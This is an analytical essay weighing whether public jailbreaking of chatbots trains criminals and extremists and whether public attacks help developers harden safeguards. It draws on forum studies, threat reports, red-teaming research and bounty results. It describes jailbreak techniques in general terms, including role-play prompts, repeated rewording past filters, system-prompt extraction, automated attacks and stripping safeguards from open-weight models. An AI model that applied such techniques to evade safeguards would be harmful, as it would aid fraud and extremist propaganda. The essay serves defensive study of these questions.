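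Lakatos published these figures in December 2023, about a month before the first image of Swift appeared in the 4chan thread. People who only wanted fake nudes could already buy them, yet the competitors spent weeks looking for ways past the filters of DALL-E and Designer. Price may have been one reason, since those tools were free or cheap, but the daily contests and the praise for winners suggest that many competitors enjoyed beating the filters. Buying images doesn't provide that enjoyment, so a well-defended public model can still attract people who want the practice, even when the pictures are easy to get elsewhere.

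## Reports of criminal and extremist use

The last step in the claim is that jailbreaking skills developed in public reach people who do harm. A hobbyist who has learned to jailbreak could turn to crime or extremism, or someone who already means harm could learn from hobbyists or copy their prompts. Researchers would have to follow people for years to establish the first, but they could establish the second by finding out where an offender's method came from.

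Much of the evidence comes from security companies that monitor criminal forums and sell protection against the threats they find there. They have access to forums that few academics reach, but they also sell more when a threat looks large. Even an accurate report of a post offering a jailbreak is not evidence that the jailbreak works or, if it does, that it has harmed anyone.

### Offers and boasts

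Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The next day, a Russian-speaking user of a dark web forum claimed to have bypassed its restrictions on security topics, and shared a file and a demonstration. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* records the claim but does not mention any test of the file. The user claimed to have extracted the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and to have exploited gaps in it. But Fable 5's safeguards also include separate classifiers, which reading the system prompt does not defeat. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in July and found no universal jailbreak. The forum user may have found a narrower jailbreak or one that Anthropic had fixed by then, or may not have found one.

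ZeroFox, a security company, found no offers of a Fable 5 jailbreak on Telegram. It did find a Telegram user who claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8, but the user posted this on 8 June, the day before Fable 5 came out, so people were already offering jailbreaks before the release. A user of another forum mentioned that Telegram channels sold jailbreak prompts cheaply. ZeroFox considers it almost certain that criminals will keep looking for weaknesses in these models. That is a safe prediction, but it doesn't cover whether they will succeed.

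Larger numbers are no better as a measure of jailbreaking. BI.ZONE's *Threat Zone 2026* (2026) draws on more than 7,400 posts from underground forums and Telegram channels. The posts mention AI models and tools of any kind, so a question about which chatbot translates best would count, and jailbreaking is only one of the subjects they cover.

For *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected every post and comment made between February 2018 and January 2026 in nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a large English-language dark web forum. Of 373,024 posts and comments, 1,102 (0.30 per cent) contained a term connected with AI. Of these, 83 appeared in the 58 months before ChatGPT's release and 1,019 in the three years or so after it. Interest in AI rose steeply but was still a tiny part of what fraudsters discussed. The group of search terms that included jailbreaks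 matched 77 times, or about once in every 4,800 posts and comments, and the names of chatbots made for criminals matched 109 times. Searches for fixed terms miss posts that use other words, but they would have to miss a great many for jailbreaking to be a major subject in these communities.

Some of the AI chatbots that criminals advertise do not exist. Cisco Talos, the research arm of a company that sells network security, tried to buy access to FraudGPT, a chatbot advertised for writing malicious software and scam pages. After long negotiation, the seller supplied a username and password that did not work, then asked for cryptocurrency to get past the login page. Several other would-be customers reported the same experience. This finding deserves more trust than most claims from security companies, because Cisco would have gained more from reporting a dangerous product.

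The best evidence on such products comes from academics. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, used the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels. They selected 97,895 threads that matched AI-related keywords and began between November 2022 and December 2025. Two of the researchers analysed 3,203 of these threads, and one read more than 20,000 further discussions. They later took another sample covering the first half of 2026.

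Until late 2024, sellers on most major forums advertised chatbots without safeguards, often claiming to have trained them specially for crime. Hughes and colleagues found very little discussion of whether these products were useful. Forum members asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking, or complained that the code did not work without expert help. The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had learned to hack from such a chatbot or built a working tool with one.

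People who said they had developed one of the best-known products eventually described it as "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and said anyone could get the same or better results with a well-known jailbreak. They had a motive to play down the product because they were complaining about hostile press coverage, but critical forum members had already reached the same conclusion.

If these developers were telling the truth, their customers were paying for something that hobbyists gave away. Many sellers can also depend on a few suppliers. In 2023 research cited by Hughes and colleagues, Lin and colleagues examined 212 criminal services and found only eight underlying services. The number of people selling unrestricted chatbots is therefore a poor guide to how many can bypass a model's safeguards.

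Discussion of these products declined after early 2024. Discussion of using AI to mass-produce articles for advertising websites also declined after an early peak, and Hughes and colleagues suspect that people had found methods that worked and no longer needed to ask. Discussion can decline because a method worked or because it failed, and telling which requires reading the posts. The posts suggest that the criminal chatbots failed, because users reported successes with mass-produced articles but hardly any with these products.

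### How long criminals' jailbreaks last

Hughes and colleagues saw a shift in the forums, where many members wanted to jailbreak ordinary commercial models instead. Cisco Talos also reports, without giving a count, that many criminals do this because models without safeguards need powerful computers and sellers of criminal chatbots are often frauds.

Forum members had early successes with jailbreaking, but frustration was widespread after late 2024. Working methods became hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Many members reported that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak than American ones. Jailbreaking was still a major concern on the forums in 2026, but the methods had grown more elaborate.

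In 2023, by contrast, at least one of the strongest public prompts had been online for more than 240 days before OpenAI's November update. Two prompts that lasted that long would be enough for a year, compared with 52 that lasted a week each. This comparison exaggerates the change because it sets one of the most durable prompts of 2023 against what later users usually experienced. The later figures also come from users' complaints, and people whose methods still worked had good reason not to mention them. But the direction of the change agrees with the UK AI Security Institute's finding that its experts needed much longer to break a newer model.

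When jailbreaks soon stop working, offenders who only copy prompts have to keep finding new suppliers, learn to write jailbreaks themselves, or give up on the best-defended models. Hughes and colleagues mostly saw people give up on those models. Forum members instead shared jailbreaks for models that run on a user's own computer, where a developer cannot block them, although they found these models slower and much less useful. The researchers did not see members working together to improve prompts, as users of image and music generators do. If strong safeguards were pushing offenders to acquire attack skills, one would expect to see them practising those skills on these forums.

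Old prompts also stay online after they stop working. Stevens found an advertisement for a free ChatGPT jailbreak that had been up since 2023. After three years of updates, the jailbreak is far more likely to be obsolete than to work, but a count of jailbreak offers would include the advertisement.

Much of the AI trade on these forums involves no jailbreaking. Members resell accounts on the main chatbot services and ask for help regaining access after a ban. In 2026, more of them wanted to remove the marks that image generators add to pictures. Hughes and colleagues also noticed a rise in fake offers of access to Claude, so counts of accounts for sale are unreliable.

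Hughes and colleagues suggest that prices could measure how well safeguards work. In the spring of 2023, one forum user offered to turn photographs of women into nude images for $1 each, or $75 for 90. If image models became harder to misuse, such services should become more expensive. A fall in price would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that safeguards had weakened, that more people had learned to evade them, or that sellers had switched to models with no safeguards. A researcher would need to know which model each seller was using. Nobody seems to have tracked prices for jailbroken language models over time, and the offers that ZeroFox found on Telegram did not give prices.

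### Harm that did not need a jailbreak

Developers' reports are the best source on harm, because developers can see what offenders ask for. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a fake dating agency, very probably run from Cambodia. OpenAI estimates that it was defrauding hundreds of victims a month. The agency's workers used ChatGPT to write advertisements aimed at Indonesian men and to compose affectionate messages. They also used it to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and to produce daily reports on how much money the gang hoped to take from each victim. Some told ChatGPT that they were scam workers, for example when asking for tax advice.

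OpenAI's account of this operation does not mention a jailbreak, and neither does its account of a second group, which posed as lawyers who could recover money people had lost to fraud. Most of the work in both schemes looked like ordinary business correspondence. Unlike a request for ransomware, a request for a romantic message or a translation gives a model no obvious reason to refuse unless it can tell that the recipient is a victim. The offenders mainly had to avoid drawing attention to their purpose, which takes much less skill than getting past a refusal.

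In another case, ChatGPT refused to help a user connected with Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. According to those reports, the wider effort employed at least hundreds of people and used AI models that ran on its own computers. An organisation of that size has little need for help from hobbyists who jailbreak models. The safeguard worked in this case, but a single company's refusal can do little to stop a determined government.

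These cases are a biased sample because OpenAI can report only on accounts that it detected, and a skilled jailbreaker may be harder to detect than a scammer who mentions his work while asking about taxes. OpenAI also relied mainly on what the scammers typed and could not verify their claims about victims and income. The report is therefore good evidence that serious offenders can operate without jailbreaks, but it does not show how many others use them.

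Hughes and colleagues found a similar pattern on the forums. Members used language models mainly for advertising websites, automated social media accounts, romance scams and other schemes that need a lot of text. In threads up to December 2025, the researchers found no credible account of a member using a language model to discover a new software flaw or meaningfully improve malicious software. From January 2026 many members adopted Claude for programming, but mostly for routine code that any business might need, and beginners complained that they could not get anything useful from it.

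Stevens describes more serious activity, in which attackers have used AI to write and repair code, to move the servers from which they control infected machines, and to support extortion. Both accounts can be right, because Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join, and the most capable criminals may avoid them. But Stevens does not establish whether the attackers had to jailbreak anything or, if they did, where they learned how. Among the cases with documented victims, Storm-2139 comes closest to a trade in bypassed safeguards, and it depended on stolen credentials.

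### Far-right users who taught one another

The clearest evidence that people with harmful aims learn these skills from one another comes from *Say it's only fictional* (Molas and Lopes, 2024), a study for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague. Molas and Lopes followed dozens of far-right groups and threads on 4chan, Telegram, X and Reddit from late 2023 to the summer of 2024. They selected 337 relevant messages, comments and images from more than 100 posts, 7,082 replies, and thousands of pictures and videos.

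Members of these groups asked which tool had produced a picture, and others told them. When a model would not produce a racist joke, several people suggested different wordings until one worked. One user who was dubbing a Nazi meeting into English said he would share his technique once he had solved one remaining problem. People also reported what had got them banned and for how long, so others could learn a tool's limits without losing their own accounts.

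This is the kind of collective practice that the training claim describes, and it resembles the 4chan competitions of the same period. But these people were already in far-right groups and learned to evade filters because they wanted propaganda, so most of them probably did not become extremists through jailbreaking. The study therefore supports the second route, in which people who already mean harm pick up the skill, and it contains no example of a curious hobbyist who moved into extremism.

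Safeguards hindered these users, who complained that old methods had stopped working. One offered a way round Bing's filter that took between five and ten attempts, but every failed attempt raised the risk of a ban. One poster joked or complained that only 23 people were left in a thread because Bing had banned almost everyone else. Some asked other members to make pictures for them, so they avoided the risk of a ban but got no practice in evading the filters. Others created material on a less restricted service and then returned to a mainstream platform to spread it.

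Molas and Lopes sometimes give safeguards more credit than the evidence allows. One user complained that Udio, a music generator, would produce only 32 seconds of a song and did not follow the lyrics. Molas and Lopes think the tool had probably detected that the lyrics were extremist and deliberately changed them, but a limit on song length and an unreliable model would have produced the same complaint.

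The study also can't show how common such behaviour was. The researchers looked for AI in groups they had chosen for their far-right content, then kept the posts that fitted their subject. Such a sample would contain hundreds of examples whether one extremist in ten was learning to evade filters or one in a thousand. The sample also ends in the summer of 2024, just before criminals began to complain that jailbreaks no longer lasted.

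Some members kept their methods secret, as the Discord users of 2023 had. They asked others to send prompts privately or not to post them, because they feared a public explanation would get the method blocked or the account closed. Extremists who had only the public posts would then see the pictures but not learn how to make them.

### From hobby to crime

Computer hacking is the obvious precedent for a hobby that became a route into crime. According to Hughes and colleagues, small groups of enthusiasts in the 1980s and early 1990s built their own tools and broke into networks largely to test their skill. Larger communities formed in the 1990s. Newcomers started with other people's tools, which they barely understood, and some gradually became skilled. Criminals later found that they could earn more by selling a complete service than by selling tools, and their customers no longer had to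 learn much. Most cybercrime today uses ready-made code and services.

Jailbreaking followed a similar course in much less time. A few people invented prompts in late 2022, many more copied them in 2023, and ready-made services followed that autumn. If the parallel holds, public release trained people most in its first year or two, when beginners still had to handle the prompts themselves. After that, the growing market would have added users without adding skilled ones.

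The comparison is weaker for the step into crime. A young hacker who breaks into a company's network has already committed an offence and can use the same skill to steal, but a hobbyist who gets a chatbot to write something forbidden has usually broken only the service's rules. To make money from it, the hobbyist still has to find victims, reach them and collect payment, which are the difficult parts of most cybercrime and are not learned through jailbreaking. A hobbyist's skill is more likely to help an existing gang than to be enough to start a new one.

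Data from Dread suggest that people rarely move between parts of criminal work. Sundriyal and colleagues divided the nine communities into six stages of fraud, from technical tools to money laundering. Of 50,761 accounts, 71.6 per cent posted about only one stage. Only 89 accounts (0.18 per cent) posted about at least one earlier stage and all three later ones (false identities, attacks on banks and laundering). These accounts had typically been active for more than two years. Their owners may have learned the work gradually, but an account that stays active for longer also has more chances to post in different communities, even if its owner knew everything at the start.

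The hacking community produced 682 of the 1,102 posts and comments that mentioned AI. The community for attacks on banks produced three, the first in May 2024, and the one for laundering produced five. Of the 15,025 accounts that had posted about hacking, 539 (3.6 per cent) had also posted about attacks on banks. Sundriyal and colleagues consider this overlap small, since they expected about 892 accounts by chance. But their expected figures are almost identical for any two pairs of stages with the same number of communities, whatever their size, so they seem not to have allowed for how small the banking community is. About 26 per cent of the accounts in the banking community had also posted about hacking, compared with 30 per cent of all accounts, which is a much smaller difference.

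Of the available data, these figures come closest to measuring movement from technical talk to operations, but they have serious limits. Sundriyal and colleagues did not report the order in which people joined the communities, and a post about attacking banks does not prove that its author attacked one. The data also cover only people who had already reached a fraud forum, so they exclude hobbyists who stayed on Reddit.

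Criminals can also bring existing skills to jailbreaking. In late 2025, one forum member told others that jailbreaking was just social engineering (deceiving people into giving away information or access) with a machine as the target. Hughes and colleagues see this as an example of criminals fitting a new technology into what they already know. An experienced fraudster may therefore be good at jailbreaking without spending any time with hobbyists. If many offenders learned this way, withholding a model from the public would have denied them access to it but very little training.

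A hobbyist may gain contacts as much as technique from a jailbreaking group. Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers to hacking forums valued the company of other members as highly as the knowledge, and disliked the idea of learning from a chatbot. They conclude that people have overstated the role of jailbroken models in teaching hacking. David McCarthy's group of almost 9,000 jailbreakers includes some members with much darker motives than curiosity, so a hobbyist there could meet someone who wants to pay for a working method. This route seems plausible, but no published case documents it.

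Researchers could test whether people move from sharing jailbreaks to crime by checking how many of the accounts that shared jailbreaks in 2023 later appeared on criminal forums. They would compare these accounts with others that had posted equally often about ChatGPT but never about jailbreaks. Even this study might not settle the question. Suppose 16 of the 803 accounts in the 2023 data later appeared on a criminal forum, compared with eight of 803 similar accounts. The first group's rate would be twice as high, but chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in ten. The study could also miss people, because many change their usernames when they start committing crimes.

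Even a few hobbyists turning to crime could still matter, because one skilled person can supply many others. If one in a thousand members of a 9,000-member group began selling jailbreaks, there would be nine suppliers, and Lin and colleagues' finding suggests that nine could support hundreds of services. But the training claim also requires that these few people learned their skill from public models, which the forum studies cannot show.

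### Models with their safeguards removed

Offenders often don't need to jailbreak open-weight models, contrary to what the training claim assumes, because someone has already removed the safeguards and published the result. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from May 2026, reports that Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, listed more than 6,000 models that people had stripped of safeguards using one recent method, up from about 600 in 2024. The figure counts models, not users, and leaves out models altered by other methods. Many of the models counted are probably variants of one another.

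Removing safeguards used to require an expert. Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice sells AI security, told NPR that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 could now do it. Schwartz has a commercial interest in the threat, but the growth in the number of models supports his main point. Most users do not have to remove safeguards themselves, since they can download a model that someone else has altered.

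Alice found an exchange on a cybercrime forum in which a user who wanted to make scam calls asked how to get round a model's safeguards, and another user recommended a program that removes them. In 2023 the answer would probably have been a prompt, and the user might have learned something from adapting it when it failed. An altered model has no refusals to get past, so using one gives no practice in jailbreaking.

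Evidence of harm from altered models is still anecdotal. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, reported that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used one to research an attack on a building in the United States. Like the forum user's claim about Fable 5, this is a boast, and nobody has reported whether the model's answers were correct. Better evidence will be hard to get because these models run on private computers, where developers cannot see the requests and so cannot publish an equivalent of OpenAI's threat reports.

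The main reply to this objection is that the most capable models remain closed. The International AI Safety Report, cited by NPR, and the UK AI Security Institute both estimate that open-weight models are less than a year behind. The gap matters most in cybersecurity, where closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Until open-weight models can offer the same help, anyone who wants it has to get past a safeguard or steal access.

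The difference is also larger in practice than these estimates suggest. A $400 laptop can run only a small model, and most people cannot afford the hardware for a large one, such as DeepSeek v3. Forum members who switched to models on their own computers complained about speed and quality, and Cisco Talos cites the need for powerful machines as a reason criminals keep attacking commercial services.

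How useful jailbreaking skill remains therefore depends on the crime. A romance scammer needs fluent messages in the right language, which a modest open-weight model can write. A closed model's lead is of almost no use to the scammer, and with an altered model, no company can read the conversation and close the account. Most of the criminal use that Hughes and colleagues describe is of this kind. A group that breaks into well-protected networks could benefit greatly from even a six-month lead, because a flaw is most valuable before anyone else has found it.

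But the closed models that would help these attackers most are often the hardest to jailbreak, as the tests by FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute showed. A hobbyist who learned on weaker chatbots probably couldn't supply what such a group wants. The attackers would also need to understand the output, since forum members found that AI helped people who could already program far more than it helped beginners. Jailbreaking skill is therefore most useful to a small number of capable offenders, who are also the most able to learn it without a public forum.

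People who can jailbreak closed models have an advantage only until open-weight models catch up. During those months, defenders can use the closed models without a jailbreak to find and repair the flaws that attackers could exploit. Once someone has removed the safeguards from an equally capable open-weight model, a criminal service with enough computing power can rent it to customers who have neither hardware nor skill. A jailbreak for the older closed model is then of little use, however long its author spent learning to write it.

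## Evidence that public attacks improve defences

When someone tries to jailbreak a hosted model, the developer gets a record of the attempt that it can use to block later ones. OpenAI has long defended early release on these grounds. Four months after ChatGPT's launch, the company wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because it could not predict all the ways people would abuse its technology. It therefore released each system to a gradually growing number of people, watched for misuse, and built safeguards against what it saw. It kept its most capable models on its own service partly so that it could do this.

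OpenAI made this argument before it released ChatGPT. In a post about offering GPT-3 to outside developers and researchers, which it began doing in June 2020, it reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most, and that it could not have learned this without real use. But it learned this from a service for developers and researchers, so the finding does not necessarily support giving everyone access.

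In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI wrote that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It reasoned that AI improves in steps, so a developer can make the next system safe by learning from the current one. It contrasted this with its caution in 2019 over GPT-2, which it had at first withheld for fear of malicious use. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He saw the staged release of GPT-2 as an early example of learning from each release.

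The argument is weaker when a new model is very different from the last one. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, told Fortune that the approach works best when releases are frequent and changes are small, and doubted that OpenAI's systems would always fit that pattern. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, warned that a gradual rollout may still expose the world to harmful abilities before the developer has dealt with them. OpenAI partly concedes this, saying in the same post that it may limit some future models to trusted users.

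### How an attack becomes a safeguard

The best published example of the process dates from just before ChatGPT. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid 324 people to get its chatbots to say offensive or harmful things. At each turn of a conversation, the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a second model that scored replies for harmlessness.

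They then used the scores to build two protected versions of the chatbot. One wrote 16 replies and showed the worker only the two that scored as least harmful. They trained the other to write replies that scored well. Workers attacked both versions, along with unprotected chatbots. The 16-reply version was the hardest to attack at every model size, though often because it gave evasive answers. The trained chatbots became harder to attack as they got larger, while the unprotected ones did not.

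This is direct evidence that a developer can use attacks to improve defences. It is weaker evidence that those defences stop new kinds of attack, because the crowd that attacked the improved models had also supplied the attacks used to train them. To find out whether a safeguard works more widely, a developer has to test it against attacks kept out of training, preferably from people who had no part in the first round.

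Developers can use the same records to build classifiers, since each attack provides an example of a request or reply to block. They can also rerun old attacks against every new version to check that a repaired weakness has not come back.

Developers can improve defences without attacks from the public, so public attacks help only by adding to what developers' own searches find. Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted an account of how OpenAI updated ChatGPT several times in its first few months by having one chatbot attack another and adding the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data. By 2026, OpenAI was also running a very large automated search for universal jailbreaks.

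An experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, suggests why the number of attackers might matter. Redwood tried to train a story-writing model never to describe violence. According to a 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, about 6,000 examples of failure only halved the failure rate, and people who wrote clever prompts could always get round the restriction.

Suppose that every further 6,000 failures halved the rate again. If the model failed once in 100 attempts, testers would need 600,000 attempts to collect 6,000 failures. If it failed once in 100,000, they would need 600 million. A small paid team would soon find too few failures to learn from, but a service with hundreds of millions of users would still produce them. A developer would need fewer attempts if it hired skilled attackers, who succeed more often, and it could also use software to make huge numbers of attempts.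 But a large public is most useful when a model already resists most attacks, which is also when each successful attack is most dangerous.

### Paid testers and ChatGPT's first users

Anthropic's paid testers can be compared with ChatGPT's first users because both groups attacked similar chatbots within months of each other. Anthropic's 324 testers made 38,961 attacks. Most worked through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations. At those rates, all the attacks would have cost roughly $58,000 to $74,000. About 50 people made about 80 per cent of the attacks, averaging some 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30.

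Role-play, in which a user asks the model to play a character with no scruples, was among the first jailbreaks that ChatGPT's users found, within a day or so of its release. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that their collection of attacks, which came from more than 300 paid testers, lacks this type.

However, the testers had much less opportunity. They made only 3,081 attacks on the largest trained chatbot, which was the one most like ChatGPT. If one in a hundred of the million people who signed up for ChatGPT in its first week or so tried a single jailbreak, they made 10,000 attempts on one model, more than three times as many.

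The testers also worked quickly. They could complete at least ten conversations an hour and usually chose a new topic each time. They did not know which chatbot they were talking to, so they could not easily build on a weakness they had found. By contrast, some of the amateurs Inie and colleagues interviewed spent a whole afternoon on one attack. Anthropic might have learned much more from the same testers if it had paid them to spend longer on one model.

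A stronger objection is that developers already knew about these attacks. Anthropic's staff had found role-play attacks through informal testing, without a public release. OpenAI's warning at launch suggests its staff had also seen ChatGPT follow harmful instructions. If a developer already knows about a type of attack and lacks a reliable fix, it may learn little from thousands more examples from the public. A company that wants to release a model early also has a motive to exaggerate what it will learn.

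This objection is convincing about whether such attacks exist, but less so about how serious they are. Staff can discover in an afternoon that role-play works, but they are less likely to discover which version will spread, how consistently it works for strangers, or what people will ask for once they have it. Before each launch, a developer could list the attacks it expects and leave the list with an outside body. Comparing that list with what users find in the first month would show how much the developer already knew and how much it learned from the release.

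GPT-4 is a rougher test of whether public attacks improve defences. OpenAI spent more than six months making it safer before releasing it in March 2023, and the public was attacking ChatGPT for the last three and a half of those months. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. Yet in Shen and colleagues' tests, the average forum jailbreak worked equally often on both models. The two results come from different sets of questions, but they suggest that OpenAI had improved how it handled requests made without a jailbreak and had done little about the jailbreaks in circulation.

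OpenAI's November 2023 update stopped most forum jailbreaks from working on GPT-3.5. This is the best evidence from the early years that public attacks improved a defence, although the update came slowly and lightly rewording the jailbreaks could partly get around it.

FAR.AI's results from July 2026 show that public exposure alone is not enough to secure a model. People had been attacking Google's and xAI's chatbots for years, yet publicly documented techniques still produced universal jailbreaks on those companies' models, but none on the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. All four companies could read the same forums, so the difference probably comes from how they used the information.

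A developer can therefore learn from attacks on other companies' models. A company that held its own model back could still read about a technique that worked on ChatGPT and test for it. If removing one public model would barely reduce the practice jailbreakers get, it would also barely reduce the number of published techniques that defenders can study. The exceptions are attacks on safeguards that only one company uses, and unpublished attacks, which only the developer of the attacked model can see.

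### Bounty programmes

A bounty programme pays outsiders to find weaknesses. It can give a developer many of the attacks that a release would attract, without first giving everyone access to a dangerous model.

Anthropic has published unusually full results from a two-month exercise in which people attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by an early version of the company's classifiers. Under the rules, which Willison quotes, entrants had a list of ten forbidden questions, and an attack counted as a universal jailbreak only if the model answered all ten in detail. According to Anthropic's announcement in early 2025, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on the exercise, with up to $15,000 on offer, and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

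That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a better one and let anyone attack it for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total. Four of them passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $55,000, about $15 per hour of testing, but nearly all the participants received nothing.

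Anthropic's results do not show that an open challenge finds what an invited group misses, because the two groups attacked different versions of the system. The open challenge produced a universal jailbreak in a week, with only slightly more hours of work than the invited group. But the version it attacked had to let through many harmless requests that the invited group's version would have refused.

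In either case, Anthropic learned about the weakness before relying on the new classifiers to protect a more dangerous model. It did so by giving volunteers a test version and questions whose answers it could check. An open challenge still gives people practice, as the contests do, so it does not avoid the harm described by the training claim. A programme for vetted entrants largely avoids this harm, because its organisers can choose people who already have the skill.

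OpenAI ran a vetted bounty in 2025, offering $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Entrants had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. This keeps working methods off the forums, but outsiders have to rely on the company's account of what the entrants found. Anthropic set up another bounty in 2026, after the dispute over Fable 5.

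The size of a bounty also affects who enters. A $25,000 prize is attractive to a hobbyist or a student, but someone who could sell a working jailbreak to criminals might earn more over time. A skilled professional may prefer a salary to several weeks of work with a small chance of winning. Bounties therefore work best alongside paid specialists, who can spend longer on attacks that others don't have the patience for.

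Bounties cannot easily reveal misuse that nobody thought of, because the developer chooses the questions and entrants look for ways to get them answered. No entrant in a contest about chemical weapons would have discovered the fake dating agency, which OpenAI found because the scammers were using its service. OpenAI's claim about learning from real use is much stronger for this kind of discovery than for jailbreaks, since a developer can learn most of what it needs to know about how its safeguards break by paying testers, but has to watch real users to find out what they do with the model.

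### The dispute in software security

Software security experts had a similar debate twenty years earlier about whether finding and publishing flaws makes anyone safer. The usual argument in favour assumes that programs contain a limited number of flaws, so each one that a researcher finds and a company repairs leaves one fewer for attackers.

In his 2005 paper *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, Eric Rescorla questioned whether finding and publishing software flaws improves security. He examined records of reported flaws and could not rule out that people kept finding them at the same rate for years. If so, repairs were not noticeably reducing the number of flaws left to find. Meanwhile, attackers could use a published flaw against anyone who had not yet installed the repair.

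How much repairing flaws improves a program's defences depends on how many flaws it has. Suppose researchers repair 100 flaws and attackers find flaws at random. If the program had 10,000 flaws, attackers would find only 1 per cent fewer, compared with 50 per cent fewer if it had 200.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful result a year later in *Milk or Wine*. They studied seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give security unusual priority. People reported flaws in its oldest code less and less often, which suggests that fewer were left to find. But the process was slow, and half of these flaws took at least 2.6 years to find. Few programs get as much attention from security experts, so OpenBSD may show what is possible more than what is typical.

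Neither result carries over directly to language models. Ozment and Schechter could see the supply of vulnerabilities shrink because much of the code stayed the same throughout the period. A developer replaces its model every few months, and the new one has different parameters and may have different weaknesses. The developer keeps its collection of attacks, its classifiers and its staff's knowledge from one model to the next, so any lasting benefit from public attacks should appear in those.

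Fixes for jailbreaks are also less complete than fixes for ordinary software bugs. A programmer can usually correct the faulty line and check that the bug is gone, but a jailbreak has no such line to correct. The model has learned to respond helpfully to an enormous range of wording, and the developer can only make it less likely to do so in certain cases. *Jailbroken*, a 2023 study, found that safety training helps but leaves models vulnerable, even after extensive red teaming.

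An automated attack from the same year made the problem more obvious. In *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, the security expert Schneier discusses a method that can produce a practically unlimited number of different jailbreaks. He points out that OpenAI could block any one of them but had no general fix. This is Rescorla's worst case if each prompt is counted separately, but there may be far fewer broad techniques. FAR.AI needed only about 60 for its test, and a developer that defends against one technique blocks many prompts at once.

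Researchers developed these attacks on two small open-weight models, but many also worked on the companies' own services. The attacks succeeded 87.9 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5, 66 per cent on PaLM 2 and 53.6 per cent on GPT-4, but only 2.1 per cent on Claude 2. Several companies' models can therefore share a weakness that is more serious in some than in others. A software flaw usually affects one product, so its maker can fix it for everyone, but a jailbreaker who reports a shared weakness only to OpenAI does not make Google's users safer.

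A repair can also remove something that people need. Willison (2026) quotes an argument about requests that got past Fable 5's cyber safeguards by asking the model to find and fix software faults. Defenders make such requests every day, so Anthropic could not block them without making the model worse at security work. Software companies sometimes face the same choice, but most software repairs do not stop a program from doing its job.

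Users of a hosted model do not have to install repairs, so AI developers avoid the installation delays that worried Rescorla, and publishing an attack is dangerous only until the developer responds. Open-weight models lack this advantage, and some people keep an old version because they want its weaknesses.

### Private reports and public posts

In 2022 and 2023, jailbreakers usually published what they found. Fortune (2023) described Alex Albert, who ran the website Jailbreak Chat, as a 22-year-old student who saw each refusal as a puzzle he could solve. The site was as useful to OpenAI's staff as to people looking for a working prompt.

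The main argument for publishing attacks is that everyone can learn from them, including rival developers and researchers who want to verify them. Publication also pressures companies that would otherwise do nothing. Schneier feared that people would cite the automated attack as a reason to oppose open-weight models. He thought this would be a terrible argument, because studying open systems was essential to learning how to protect closed ones.

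But anyone can copy a published jailbreak, and a good description of the type of attack would give other developers most of what they need. When the UK AI Security Institute published how long its experts took to break two models, readers could see how much the safeguards had improved without learning how to defeat either model.

Software researchers often compromise by reporting a flaw privately and publishing it after a deadline, commonly 90 days. A deadline makes less sense for jailbreaks, because a company that runs its own service can block a particular prompt within days but may not have fixed the underlying weakness after a year. It might be better for jailbreakers to publish the type of attack once the developer has blocked the prompt, and to keep the wording private for as long as it works on any major model.

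Such a rule works only if someone can receive the report, and according to Gleave, most developers of leading models have no process for receiving one. A person who finds a weakness in one of their models may have to either stay silent or post it publicly. Discord users and far-right groups often kept their methods secret because this kept them working, so a lack of published jailbreaks can mean either that a model is secure or that attackers are hiding what they've found.

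Public claims of a jailbreak are hard to judge even when the claimant is well known. In June 2026 Pliny the Liberator, a prominent jailbreaker, claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards shortly after its launch, and published what he said was its system prompt. Anthropic replied that his examples did not prove a real jailbreak, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026), but Schneier's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treated the bypass as a fact. Screenshots of the model's answers cannot settle the dispute, because readers need to know whether the answers were correct, whether they went beyond what the model was meant to allow, and whether the method works on other requests.

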